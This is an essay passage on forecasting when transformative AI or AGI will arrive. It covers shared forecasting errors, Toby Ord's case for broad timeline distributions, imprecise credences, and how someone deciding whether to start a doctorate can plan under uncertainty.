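*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and Todd's own figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. Of the groups compared, mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Pooling these groups' forecasts would probably have produced an estimate that was too low.

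The forecasters' shared mistake is weak evidence about the next four years, because they may all have missed the same thing, so it gives Ruth little reason to raise everyone's figures. Many of them have also moved their dates since, and if she raises figures they have already corrected, she will count the correction twice.

The next shared error could be in the opposite direction. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's researchers. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave a date between July and September 2027, and extending what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The date was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress. If METR's estimate is too high, the February date is too early, and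 averaging it with the others would reduce the error but not remove it. The other methods rely on different data, but much of that also comes from Anthropic.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement is a broad distribution. To justify a narrow one, a person would have to think it very unlikely that her peers see things more clearly than she does, but Ord says that among equals this happens half the time. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also considers it reasonable to take the simple average of the probabilities that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave for each year in their 2023 distributions.

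Ord thinks a broad distribution should change how people plan. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the same companies will probably lead. If it arrives in 2035, a financial crash may have ruined some of those companies, China may have overtaken the West in making chips, and unemployment may be above 10%. People who warned that AI would transform the world by 2028 may have lost influence. Some plans suit only early arrival, while others, such as founding a research field or finishing a doctorate, are useful mainly if AI arrives late. Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for early arrival, but worries that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it, as they did before.

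Some people accept the distribution but still think most of this work should assume early dates. They argue that an early arrival is more dangerous, that a world like today's is easier to plan for, and that most work done for an early arrival will still be useful if AGI comes late. This is a claim about where effort does most good, so it doesn't conflict with Ord's view of the probabilities. However, the importance of preparing for AGI in 2028 isn't evidence that it is likely to arrive then.

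Others complain that Ord's milestone is too vague. His examples of it, such as AI that could take over the world or AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, could happen years apart. Ord agrees that they could, but he thinks that with a precise milestone, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, people would still have to forecast how it relates to the changes they care about. The date of such a milestone might also depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans. This is less of a problem for Ruth, because her test covers the work she would be trained to do.

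People can also use a broad distribution as an excuse for never changing their minds. Ord published his before METR reported on Anthropic. If METR's findings were twice as likely if transformative AI is coming within five years as if it isn't, Ord should raise his probability of that from 20% to 33%. His median should also move earlier, even if he keeps some probability on the 2070s.

### One probability or a range

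A broad distribution covers many dates but still gives a single probability for each. Ruth could be less definite and say her evidence supports any probability from 15% to 45% for AGI by the end of 2030. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence.

She has a good reason to use one. Her answer was 31% or 26% depending on how she averaged, and it also depended on whom she asked. Without the engineer, the simple average would be about 17%, and without the economist it would be about 43%. Reporting exactly 31% suggests that her evidence is precise enough to distinguish 31% from 28%, which it isn't. A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, since she might give heads 50% both for a coin she has tossed a thousand times and for one she has never seen.

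Elga argues that imprecise credences lead to foolish decisions. He imagines offering someone two bets, one after the other, on an event whose probability she puts at anywhere from 10% to 80%. The first bet costs her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't. The second pays her $15 if it happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. But the first bet looks bad at 80% and the second looks bad at 10%, so she seems free to refuse both and give up the $5. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that she should choose with both bets in mind, but Elga considers and rejects rules of this kind.

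A wide range can also make it hard to learn from evidence. If Ruth began with a range from 1% to 99%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would only shift it to about 3% to 99.7%. If she refused to rule out any probability, no such evidence would narrow her range. She therefore has to start with narrower limits, which may be as much of a guess as a single number.

It seems best for her to give both the single number, for making decisions, and the range, to show how much it depends on her choices. If someone wants a date instead, she can give three, which are easier to understand than a curve and much less likely than a single date to be mistaken for a promise. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for its experts. If the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, they give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

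Ruth could tell her colleague:

> I think there's about a 30% chance that AI will pass my test by the end of 2030, though my estimate ranges from 15% to 45% depending on whom I trust. It's that high mainly because AI has been completing longer and longer tasks, but I don't go higher because AI still does worse in messy real work than on tests. I'll raise my estimate to about 50% if AI can do month-long projects without help by the end of 2027, and lower it to about 7% if it can't.

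The last two figures use the likelihoods from the earlier example of month-long projects. The colleague can question those likelihoods or the 30%, and in just over a year they will both know whether Ruth has to raise or lower her probability.

### Decisions that don't depend on the date

Ruth may not need a more accurate number than this. Suppose the doctorate is worth 10 to her if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030 and nothing if it does, while a job she could take instead is worth 6 either way. If the probability that AGI arrives by then is p, the doctorate has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p), which is higher than the job's when p is below 40%. She would therefore choose the doctorate at either 26% or 31%. At the 80% she held after listening to her friends, she would take the job. Most of her range from 15% to 45% is below 40%, but the top of it is above, so she might look for a programme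 that she can leave after two years with a master's degree.

A campaigner for pausing AI development goes further and argues that people waste time on timelines, because the danger is already close enough to act on and a plan that has to change with every new forecast is a poor one. The campaigner has seen people abandon good projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker projects that were worse even in the short run. A critic replied that many officials still don't expect powerful AI soon, and that measured forecasts have helped to get their attention. Both points seem right. The date hardly affects the case for a pause, though it does matter for decisions such as whether to start a doctorate.

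For governments, Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting decisions by the kind of evidence they depend on. Investment in innovation can continue whatever the timeline, help for displaced workers can follow what happens in the job market, and safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require officials to revise plans based on late dates.

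They acknowledge a weakness in this advice. If the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, governments may not have time to notice an event, meet and respond, so some preparations have to begin before any of these events occurs. Sarma and colleagues add that a 20% forecast is of limited use to officials unless they know how their own actions would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters for conditional estimates, such as the chance of AGI by 2030 with and without a particular policy.

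Mowshowitz suggests checking a plan against both possibilities. He thinks a plan is bad if it can't be finished before an arrival in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year. Ruth can't finish a doctorate by the end of 2027, so her plan can't fully pass. But she can choose a topic that would teach her something useful in the first year, and keep in touch with the employer she turned down.
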